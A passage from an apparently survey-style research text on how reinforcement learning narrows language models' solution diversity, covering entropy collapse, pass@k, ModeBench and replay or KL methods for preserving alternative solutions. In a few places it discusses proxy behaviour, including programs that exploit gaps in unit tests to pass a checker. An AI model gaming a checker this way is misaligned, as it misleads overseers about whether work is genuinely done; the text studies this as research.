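Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in runs that do nothing to maintain it, after which performance levels off. They fitted a simple relation between the two:

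R = −a·e^H + b

R is performance on test problems, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the formula implies a ceiling of b − a. With illustrative values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, a model scores 0.31 at an entropy of 0.5 and 0.47 at an entropy of 0.1, and the ceiling is 0.50.

They also derived an approximation for the change in entropy after one small update with learning rate η:

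ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π(y), π(y)·A(y) )

Here π(y) is a token's probability and A(y) is its advantage. Their product is the rate at which the token's logit rises, as in the log-ratio equation. The covariance is positive when the tokens the model already prefers are also the ones that training rewards. If the right token has a probability of 80%, an update widens its lead and entropy falls, whereas at 20% entropy rises at first. According to *ENVS* (2026), Cui and colleagues measured a positive covariance throughout training with four algorithms, including GRPO.

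Jin and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to find what drives the fall. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks with 64 answers per problem. The runs listed below the second GRPO run also used four updates per batch.

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy per answer | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
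| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Without negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Without positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Entropy bonus aimed at the starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

Rewarding a sampled token lowers the probability of all the tokens the model did not sample. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, positive advantages concentrate its probabilities on them. Negative advantages push likely tokens down and spread the probability over the rest, which explains why training without positive advantages more than doubled the entropy.

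The number of updates matters because GRPO can train on the same batch several times. After the first update, the batch's answers come from a slightly outdated policy, so Jin and colleagues call them off-policy data. GRPO then limits the change by *clipping*, which ignores a rewarded token once its probability has risen more than 20% above its value at sampling time. A token at 50% can therefore reach 60% before it is clipped, while a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Raising the limit from 20% to 28% gave rare tokens more room to rise, and entropy ended above its starting level.

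Entropy still fell by two-thirds with only one update per batch, when clipping has no effect. The collapse therefore does not originate from clipping or repeated updates, although both strengthen it.

*ENVS* concludes that policy-gradient training cannot increase entropy without an explicit entropy bonus. The run with the higher clipping limit is a counterexample.

The experiments also count against treating Cui and colleagues' formula as a fixed trade-off between entropy and performance. The run that held entropy near its starting level was slightly more accurate than the collapsed run. Across checkpoints and training settings, the correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the evidence on entropy and performance as conflicting and treats a causal link as an open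 question. The formula more convincingly describes runs that leave entropy uncontrolled. Cui and colleagues' own method, which restricts updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7B model and 6.4% on a 32B model, according to *Recipe*, in the documentation for the training library verl.

### More accurate first answers, fewer solvable problems

Entropy can fall merely because a model has stopped making mistakes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k before and after RLVR to see whether correct answers also disappear. They tested mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds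 of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems when both models had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose the original model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.05%, so average accuracy increases from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model has a 12% chance of solving the second.

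Yue and colleagues found that, after training, the model solved more of the Minerva problems almost every time and fewer of them only occasionally. The number of problems it never solved also rose. In one training run, accuracy per answer on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

Lucky guesses do not explain the crossover. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests.

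Overconfidence explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its output probabilities, until its entropy matched the original model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's, so the training had changed which solutions the model favoured as well as how strongly it favoured them.

Their further claim, that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the original, has weaker support. They found that the original model predicted the tokens of the trained model's answers well on average. But they tested only two problems, and good average prediction does not make a whole answer likely. If a model gives every token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 80%, the chance of producing that exact answer is about 10⁻⁹⁷. The original model might often produce another answer that uses the same method,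 or almost never do so, and the average does not show which.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, can also narrow a model. Xingyu Dang, Christina Baek and colleagues found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) that pass@k falls during this kind of training too. Imitation can have the opposite effect if the examples contain methods that are new to the model. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had a higher pass@k throughout than the original small model.

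### ModeBench: counting different correct answers

Pass@k does not distinguish between correct solutions, so d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark that does. Every problem has several valid solutions, and a program checks each answer and determines its solution mode.

| Task | What the model must do | Two answers share a mode if they have |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colour a network so that connected points differ | The same colour at every point |
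| Countdown | Reach a target number from given numbers | The same calculation, ignoring swaps such as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each given number | The same return values |
| MathIR | Choose operations that solve an equation | The same intermediate equations |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients within nutritional limits | The same set of ingredients |

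One graph problem has six points and three colours, with three points already coloured. There are exactly four valid ways to colour the other three, and rewording an answer does not add another.

A simple count of different correct answers would mix up diversity and accuracy, because a more accurate model has more chances to show variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore use *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD), the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers belong to different modes:

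PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that belong to mode c. Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly among three modes. Its PCMD is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. A second model is always right but uses one mode 90% of the time and another 10%. Its PCMD is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. In eight attempts, the second model produces more different correct solutions on average (1.57, compared with 1.27), although its correct answers are much less varied.

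The *effective number of modes*, 1/(1 − PCMD), converts the same result into a count of equally common modes. It is 3 for the first model and 1.22 for the second.

In their main experiment, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task separately, with 384 training problems and five repetitions of each run. They compared GRPO with two variants. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. PCMD on new problems fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the Python task, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it could do so for as few as 22.

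PCMD can be computed only for problems that the model answers correctly at least twice, so the set of problems being averaged can change during training. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation of Dr. GRPO, using the same problems before and after training and 64 answers to each. Diversity fell for each of three models on each of two tasks, in every repetition.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lost nearly all its variety after Dr. GRPO, with an average PCMD of 0.004. Training for 50% longer raised this only to 0.013, and a higher sampling temperature did not restore the lost modes. In the Python task, by the end of every repeat run, the model gave the same text in all eight answers to a problem. Only 1.5% of its training groups contained both right and wrong answers. The rest gave no learning signal, so in this task the collapse limited accuracy as well as variety.

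### Concentration in frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models of 2026 without training them. Averaged over the cases that they could measure for all seven, the effective number of modes ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 1,024 attempts at the harder graph-colouring problems correctly, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two correct answers to the same problem matched 95% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had used all valid colourings equally.

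More attempts helped little. With 512 attempts per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.7 colourings on these graphs. On the harder Python problems, it found an average of 1.3 out of about 355 valid sets of return values.

These results do not establish that reinforcement learning caused the concentration, because the models could not be compared with earlier versions. The instructions account for some of it, since more neutral wording in the equation-solving task gave GPT-5.6 Sol almost one more mode per eight correct answers. Turning off explicit reasoning raised Grok 4.3's PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.23 to 0.15.

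The prompts also asked for one valid answer, so the task did not require variety. Low PCMD shows that alternatives rarely appear in ordinary sampling, which is enough to keep them out of further training, but the model may still be able to produce them if asked.

### Why the measures disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol's graph colourings have a perfect pass@k but almost no variety. Entropy can also be a poor guide to variety. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between entropy and the variety of short word sequences in a model's answers, but that variety is mostly in wording, not method.

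A model with low entropy per token can still produce several methods. An entropy of 0.018 nats per token adds up to 18 nats over 1,000 tokens, equivalent to choosing among e¹⁸, or about 66 million, equally likely texts. Those texts could use many methods or just one.

Entropy can even stay stable while a model stops responding to its input. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for language-model agents, describes reasoning that turns into a template unrelated to the problem. A hypothetical agent has four standard ways of reasoning. It chooses at random between two of them in one situation and between the other two in a second situation. Its entropy within each situation, which is the usual measure of diversity, is 1 bit. If it later chooses at random among all four in both situations, that entropy rises to 2 bits, even though its reasoning no longer depends on the situation.

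One can detect this by calculating the *mutual information* between situation and reasoning, which is how much one can learn about the situation from the reasoning. In this example, it falls from 1 bit to zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a simpler warning sign. A training run kept its entropy, but the randomness had no useful direction and accuracy swung up and down.

Counting modes avoids these problems only if the definition of a mode fits the purpose. ModeBench counts (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9) as different Countdown solutions, though few people would call them different methods. When d'Aliberti and colleagues merged such cases, the measured variety fell, and their comparisons were affected most in the Python task.

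### Losing correct answers is different from learning a proxy

In ModeBench, every correct mode earns the same reward and none is the intended one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training concentrates on some equally rewarded solutions at the expense of others, but they do not test whether a proxy displaces an intended behaviour. For example, a user who wants any valid colouring loses nothing if the model always picks the same one.

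The losses that Yue and colleagues measured are closer to the case in which the intended behaviour scores higher. Correct answers to hard problems receive more reward than wrong ones, yet correct answers to some problems became too rare to appear in hundreds of samples. Training may have spread a method that works on most problems to problems where it fails, which would make the method a kind of proxy. But Yue and colleagues did not track methods, so the cause could be some other side effect of the model using the same weights for every problem.

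Neither pass@k nor PCMD can detect a proxy that satisfies the checker. Several programs that exploit gaps in the unit tests could count as several modes, so a model can score well on diversity while producing only proxies.

### Whether reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not extend a model's abilities beyond those of the original model, but they leave open whether much longer training would. If reinforcement learning could only redistribute existing probability, a lost solution would be very hard to recover. Other results suggest that the limit is less strict.

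In Jin and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with one update per batch raised average pass@64 in mathematics from 68.4% to 74.4%. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for school students, the number of problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 10 to 15 out of 30. Pass@64 also increased on programming, which the training did not include, but fell from 80.5% to 72.9% on instruction following. The original model might still have overtaken the trained one with more than 64 attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. But these results show that training does not always reduce coverage at practical sample sizes.

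The training objective also affects how much the solutions narrow. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that pass@32 on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 87.5% to 76.7% after Dr. GRPO but only to 85% after MaxRL. The MaxRL result comes from a single run, but it fits the idea that giving rare successes more weight helps to preserve them.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case, in *ProRL*, that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. This training was longer, more varied and differently regularised than the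 runs that Yue and colleagues studied, so the comparison can't isolate which change made the difference.

A KL penalty alone did not help in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With a coefficient of 0.001, it left accuracy per answer about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

The two sides also disagree because sampling cannot prove that a solution is absent. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,024 attempts will find a solution only about 10% of the time. If reinforcement learning later makes this solution common, it will appear to have created a new ability, though it may have amplified a very rare one. Training on related problems could amplify the solution even if the model never samples it during training.

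## Training methods that preserve alternative solutions in language models

Under ordinary policy-gradient training, a correct answer gets weaker updates as it becomes rarer. Researchers have tried to counter this by keeping the model's token choices random, holding the model close to its starting point, giving higher rewards for uncommon answers, or storing answers and training on them repeatedly. None of these methods uses information about which answer the designers intended, so each can preserve a proxy as well as the intended behaviour.

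### Keeping token choices random

An *entropy bonus* rewards randomness directly. Training then maximises

average reward + β · H

where H is the policy's entropy and β sets how much randomness is worth. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, point out two drawbacks. A fixed β cannot respond as the entropy changes during training, and an exact calculation of H needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory.

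Their own method, REPO, adjusts the advantage A of each sampled token instead:

A′ = A − β · (log π(token) − average log π)

The average runs over the tokens the policy might choose at that position. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%. With β at 0.1, the common token's advantage falls by 0.02 and the rare token's rises by 0.20. The variant they tested, REPO-R, makes β proportional to the size of A, so rare tokens get a larger advantage in correct answers and a less negative one in wrong answers. After each round, a controller doubles the correction if entropy is below its starting level and halves it if entropy is above. When every answer in a group is correct, A is zero and REPO-R changes nothing, so it cannot restore a tied alternative at that stage.

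Other methods change the clipping rule. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the limit on probability increases from 20% to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%. Raising the upper limit increased entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Petrenko and colleagues' version, ADAPO, adjusts the upper limit between 20% and 32% depending on the current entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues also found that a rounding error can cancel DAPO's effect. Common training software stores token probabilities in a 16-bit format, and the rounding makes the measured change in probability too large on average. Tokens whose probability is rising then reach the upper limit too early, and those whose probability is falling reach the lower limit too late. When they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, a DAPO run that had been losing entropy began to gain it. The software may therefore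 have caused some reported cases of entropy collapse.

One of their experiments is directly relevant to reachability. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, and also in the opposite order. Models trained with GRPO, which had lost most of their entropy in the first stage, learned the second task much less well than models trained with DAPO or REPO-R. However, each model seems to have kept its own algorithm in the second stage, so GRPO's worse result may come from how it trains on the second task rather than from the entropy lost in the first. Using the same algorithm for every model in the second stage would distinguish between these explanations.

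The highest score on AppWorld also came without explicit entropy control. RLOO, a simple method that uses each batch of answers for a single update, completed 79% of the normal test tasks with the more precise number format. Entropy control may mainly repair damage from training on the same batch several times.

Entropy control raises the probability of uncommon tokens whether they begin a proof by similar triangles or a spelling mistake, so it does not protect any particular solution method.

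### Charging the model for dropping old answers

The usual KL penalty, *reverse KL*, averages over the current policy's answers. *Forward KL* averages over the reference model's answers instead:

forward KL = Σ π_ref(y) log [ π_ref(y) / π(y) ]

Suppose the reference model assigns 50% probability to each of two answers. If the trained policy reduces one to 1%, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. If the policy reduces it to 0.01%, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, close to its maximum, while forward KL reaches 3.91 and would keep growing if the probability fell further.

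The effect on learning is clearer in the softmax model. With coefficient β, forward KL adds this push to the logit of answer i:

β · (π_ref(i) − π(i))

Forward KL pushes up a very rare answer with a strength of about β · π_ref(i), however rare the answer has become. The push from reverse KL includes the factor π(i), so it fades as the answer disappears. Forward KL can also preserve rare answers better because its training examples come from the reference model, so the policy does not have to rediscover them.

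*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that forward KL still fails to prevent collapse. With this penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If one strategy's reward lead is large compared with β, it takes nearly all the probability. The derivation is correct, but "nearly all" covers very different cases. With equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, the losing answer keeps about 0.5% under forward KL and about 10⁻⁴⁴ under reverse KL. Sampling can still find the first but will never find the second.

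Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, applied forward KL only where the starting model already did well:

1. Sample eight answers to each training question from the starting model.
2. Put a question in the "near-perfect" set if at least six answers are correct (seven for stronger models), and otherwise in the exploration set.
3. Draw one more answer to each near-perfect question. Store it if it is correct, and otherwise remove the question from the near-perfect set.
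4. Train on the exploration set with the ordinary reward and no KL penalty.
5. On the near-perfect set, ignore the reward and use forward KL on the stored answers.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained to turn questions into SQL database queries, using questions from the BIRD dataset. Spider is another SQL dataset with different databases. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

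| Training | BIRD, most likely answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

The two penalties did equally well on the training domain, but forward KL did better on other databases and in mathematics, where it preserved abilities that the SQL training was not meant to change.

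The forward KL method also split the questions into two sets, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of the penalty's direction. Tests of intermediate penalties between reverse and forward KL give better evidence. As the penalty moved towards forward KL, pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5%, 83.6% and then 85.7%.

When Li and colleagues preserved diversity more strongly, by using every question for both purposes with a related penalty called Jensen–Shannon divergence, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the starting model. But the accuracy of the most likely answer fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO.

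*EliteReplay* also tests the method on a newer model, with weaker results. Only 301 of 5,000 questions met the selection rule, which here required eight correct answers out of eight. After training, pass@128 on BIRD was 68–69%, about the same as with GRPO and below the starting model's 73.6%. A single stored answer will usually follow the starting model's most common approach, and questions that the starting model solves less reliably are not protected. The test also used a small penalty coefficient, 0.01, so a larger one might have preserved more diversity.

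In a mathematics experiment, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. The better KL direction therefore depends on whether the old answers are worth keeping.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* proposes a more selective target that removes the starting model's wrong answers but keeps the relative probabilities of its correct ones. But if the starting model produces a proxy 20 times as often as the intended behaviour and both pass the checker, the target preserves that imbalance.

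### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues' correction to GRPO, IPS-GRPO, pays more for uncommon outcomes. If a fraction p̂ of the sampled group reaches an outcome with reward r, each of those samples gets

r / max(p̂, ε)

where the small number ε prevents extreme values. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

Dividing an answer's reward r by its outcome's frequency p̂ is a form of fitness sharing. Answers with the same outcome form a niche, counting as fully similar to each other and unrelated to the rest. If an outcome appears m times in a group of G answers, each of those answers has a shared fitness of r/m. The outcome's frequency is m/G, so r/p̂ is the shared fitness multiplied by G. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the constant G.

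In the group with one intended answer at reward 1.0, thirteen proxies at 0.9 and two failures, ordinary GRPO gave each proxy an advantage of +0.35, so together they outweighed the intended answer's +0.69. After scaling, the intended answer's reward is 16 and each proxy's is 1.11. The advantages become +3.85 for the intended answer and −0.22 for each proxy, so the update favours the intended behaviour.

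Sinha and colleagues show that, without ε, the logit of outcome i changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ · Σ rₖ

This is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ, so each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. If the intended behaviour has a reward of 1.0 and the proxy has a reward of 0.9, the intended behaviour's share settles at 1.0/1.9, or 53%, and the proxy's at 47%. Fitness sharing gives the same proportions in the population of 20, and in both cases the proxy remains until a later selection step removes it.

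The shares also depend on what counts as one outcome. If the program counts nine variants of the proxy as separate outcomes, each worth 0.9, the intended behaviour's share drops to 1.0/9.1, or 11%.

The intended behaviour can recover quickly because the equation does not multiply rᵢ by pᵢ. With a reward gap of 0.1, an intended behaviour that starts at 0.01% becomes as likely as the proxy after about 7 units of time, compared with about 50,000 under the ordinary softmax gradient.

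Real training cannot match this, because it measures an answer's frequency within a small group. In a group of 16, an answer that appears once has a measured frequency of 1/16, even if its true probability is one in 10,000. Its reward is therefore multiplied by 16 instead of 10,000, and groups that don't contain the answer don't directly reinforce it. As the answer becomes rarer, the average push toward it shrinks again.

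Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. They measured the fraction of these answers that the trained model could produce. FlowRL is a competing method that trains a model to make each answer's probability reflect its reward.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
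| Reconstruct 3D shapes from a top view | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Find logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

On the causal task, coverage ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on group size and ε, without a steady trend. Sinha and colleagues say that large outcome spaces make the frequency estimates noisy. At the extreme, if every answer in a group counts as a different outcome, all the frequencies are equal and the scaling has no effect. They also warn that the method can preserve undesirable outcomes if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

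### Giving different solutions different prompts

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to play several numbered roles. The instruction is as plain as "You are role 3", and the model has to develop different behaviour for each number. During training, six roles answer the same question, and each answer receives

quality + gate × distance to the most similar other answer + penalties

The gate is 1 if the answer reaches a quality threshold based on five answers from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Distance measures difference in meaning. The gate and the penalties for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting make the diversity bonus harder to game.

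When asked to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the original model. The trained model's average score on seven general benchmarks also rose by 10.3 percentage points. Without the role number, the model returns to its ordinary single-answer behaviour.

Separate roles could help preserve an intended behaviour because two solutions need not compete for the same probability. Role 1 could always answer with the proxy while role 2 always answers with the intended behaviour. But the roles still share weights, and the model is rewarded only for giving answers that differ in meaning. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests science ideas and creative writing, so it remains unknown whether a role would preserve a particular solution through later training.

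### Replaying each solution equally often

In the method that d'Aliberti and colleagues call Re:Max, each training problem has its own store of answers. When the model first finds a correct answer in a new solution mode, the program saves that answer, and later answers in the same mode change nothing. Alongside ordinary training with MaxRL, the model then learns to reproduce the saved answers by minimising

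−(1/|B|) Σ log π(e | x) / |e|

where B is the set of saved answers to problem x and |e| is the length of answer e. Dividing by length keeps long answers from dominating.

Replay gives each mode equal weight, however often the model found it. If length is ignored, replay is forward KL with a new reference in which all saved answers are equally likely. Two saved answers with equal rewards therefore end up at 50% each, even if the original model strongly preferred one. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a replay weight of 0.05, the softmax model settles at about 80% for the higher-reward answer and 20% for the other. Like fitness sharing, replay does not remove the proxy.

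On ModeBench, which counts distinct correct solutions, Re:Max raised the smallest model's pass@8 by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO and nearly doubled its effective number of modes. Part of that gain could come from extra training on correct answers. To test this, d'Aliberti and colleagues replayed saved modes in proportion to how often the model had found them. Equal replay preserved more variety than this proportional replay, including about 0.6 more colourings per graph problem, although average correctness across the tasks was the same. Equal replay therefore matters for diversity, while any replay of correct answers seems to help accuracy.

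Another test changed the problem after training. The researchers took eight of a model's answers, removed an option such as one colour or ingredient, and checked whether any of the eight still worked. Models trained with replay more often had an answer that did. When none of the eight worked, these models needed fewer further attempts to find a valid answer.

On average across the three tasks that allowed a comparison, a KL penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity reduced accuracy. But the penalty did better than replay on the Python and meal-planning tasks, where the original model was already varied. The penalty can preserve only the variety in its reference model, while Re:Max is limited to preserving modes that turn up during training.

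### EliteReplay: searching for alternatives before training

Re:Max begins with an empty store, so the policy may narrow before a rare solution appears. EliteReplay fills its store first, using the original model and a version of MAP-Elites. For each of 1,000 SQL questions from BIRD, the search works as follows:

1. The original model writes eight queries, and the program keeps those that return the correct result.
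2. A second language model labels each query's general approach, such as joining tables or nesting one query inside another. The label and some structural features determine the query's archive cell.
3. The program chooses an approach that the archive lacks for this question and asks the original model to write a query that uses it, usually with a stored query of a different kind as a starting point.
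4. If the new query is correct, it goes into the cell for the approach it actually uses. It replaces a query already there only if it is shorter.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model has written 64 more queries.

The second model also generates the list of 24 approaches from correct examples, so nobody has to design a behaviour descriptor by hand. Across all questions, the search raised the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708. The final training archive held 1,500 queries.

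The policy then trained on 5,000 BIRD questions, including those 1,000, with the loss

0.95 × GRPO loss + 0.05 × replay loss

The replay loss rewards the policy for giving the archived queries a high probability. A separate program measured diversity by comparing the queries' grammatical structure, so that the evaluation did not reuse the labels that guided the search.

The starting model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, answered 25.3% of BIRD test questions correctly on the first attempt, and EliteReplay raised this to 52.5%. EliteReplay's pass@128 was 74.8%, slightly above the starting model's 73.6% and MaxRL's 73.7%. Despite the similar pass@128, EliteReplay produced 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question, compared with 6.2 for MaxRL. On Spider, which was not used in training, EliteReplay's pass@128 was 93.2%, compared with 86.9% for the best baseline.

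The most direct measure of preservation is *retention*, the share of correct strategies sampled from the starting model that still appeared in 128 answers after training. On BIRD, EliteReplay retained 62%, while GRPO and three methods meant to preserve diversity or coverage retained 34–39%. On Spider, EliteReplay retained 60% and the others 30–37%. Even the best method therefore lost 38% of these strategies on BIRD and 40% on Spider.

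A further comparison on BIRD separates the archive from the replay:

| Training | pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Imitating the archive first, then GRPO | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the archive | 74.8% | 9.1 |

Showing the model many strategies before reinforcement learning had almost no lasting effect because GRPO removed the added variety. This is good evidence that alternatives need protection throughout training. Most of the benefit came from replay: replaying ordinary samples raised the number of strategies from 3.0 to 7.4, and the quality-diversity search added another 1.7.

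All these results come from training one small model for 100 steps on one kind of task. SQL suits the method unusually well because a program can run the queries and compare their structure.

### Ambiguous questions and the limits of storage

The strategies in that comparison all return the right result, so losing one may not matter to a user. AmbiQT is closer to the problem of keeping an intended behaviour reachable, because its database questions have two valid readings and a model that can produce only one fails every user who meant the other. For example, a user might ask for the average earnings across all poker players when the database holds both individual earnings and a precomputed average.

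*EliteReplay* reports how often a set of 128 answers included correct queries for both readings of a question. The starting model covered both on 37.0% of questions, but after GRPO this fell to 4.2%. The best baseline reached 14.2%. EliteReplay reached 27.0%, almost twice the best baseline but still ten points below the starting model.

The archive probably contained few such pairs of readings, because it accepted only queries whose results matched BIRD's single reference answer. A second reading with a different result would have failed. The improvement on AmbiQT therefore seems to be a side effect of rehearsing varied queries, which may be why it was incomplete. The test also measures only whether both readings appear somewhere in 128 answers, not whether the model can choose the one the user meant.

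Replay can preserve a solution only if the search finds it and the checker accepts it. EliteReplay found no usable query for 220 of its 1,000 archive questions, and d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Re:Max. If the checker accepts a proxy and rejects the intended behaviour, replay will preserve the proxy but not the intended behaviour.

### Does moral reasoning need diversity-preserving training?

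The experiments so far use tasks with exact answers. Moral questions seem to need diversity even more, because several answers may be defensible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* using MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with detailed, human-written scoring criteria. One part covers practical dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a given ethical theory. A small language model trained to imitate GPT-5's judgments scored the answers during training.

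The comparison is between four methods that maximise reward (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) and FlowRL, which was chosen to represent diversity-seeking training. The table gives the score for a single answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | Qwen2.5-7B, theories | Llama3.1-8B, dilemmas | Llama3.1-8B, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
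| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

DAPO scored highest in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment, meaning training a model to act on human values and intentions, does not inherently require diversity-preserving algorithms. They also compared the meanings of 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions. Answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas mostly fell into one. In a dilemma about a blogger under pressure to praise a bad dress, six sampled answers from models trained with three different methods all recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

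The comparison between algorithms is weaker than it looks because the results do not divide neatly between reward-maximising and diversity-seeking methods. FlowRL, which seeks diversity, beat GRPO and PPO in every case. DAPO, the winner, also partly preserves diversity, because its looser upper clipping limit helps to maintain entropy.

FlowRL is a doubtful representative too. Its target gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(βr), and it minimises the reverse KL from the policy to that target. Written out, this is

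KL = log Z − H − β · (average reward)

where Z is a constant that makes the target's probabilities add up to one. Minimising the expression is the same as maximising reward with an entropy bonus of weight 1/β. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise notes that FlowRL remains prone to favouring a few modes, and on HypoSpace its coverage was no better overall than GRPO's. A comparison with Re:Max or a forward-KL method would be more informative.

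The score rewards good average answers, not coverage of different ones, so a model that always gives one excellent answer would score perfectly even if it had lost every other defensible view. The clustering result is more useful because it suggests that these scoring criteria favour one kind of answer, which leaves a diversity method little to preserve. But the criteria may have created that concentration on one kind of answer. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, which describes a very similar experiment, concludes more narrowly that researchers should check how a particular scoring system distributes its rewards before deciding whether training needs to preserve diversity.

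## Whether the lost behaviour is erased or only suppressed

Replay and similar methods are worth using only if an alternative behaviour is hard to recover once the policy stops producing it. The difficulty depends on what training has removed. A CoinRun agent that always runs right may still be able to detect and reach coins, in which case a small change could bring back the intended behaviour. It may instead have no internal feature that detects coins and would have to learn one. In the worst case, the network's weights have reached a state from which further training works badly.

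### Solutions the model no longer starts

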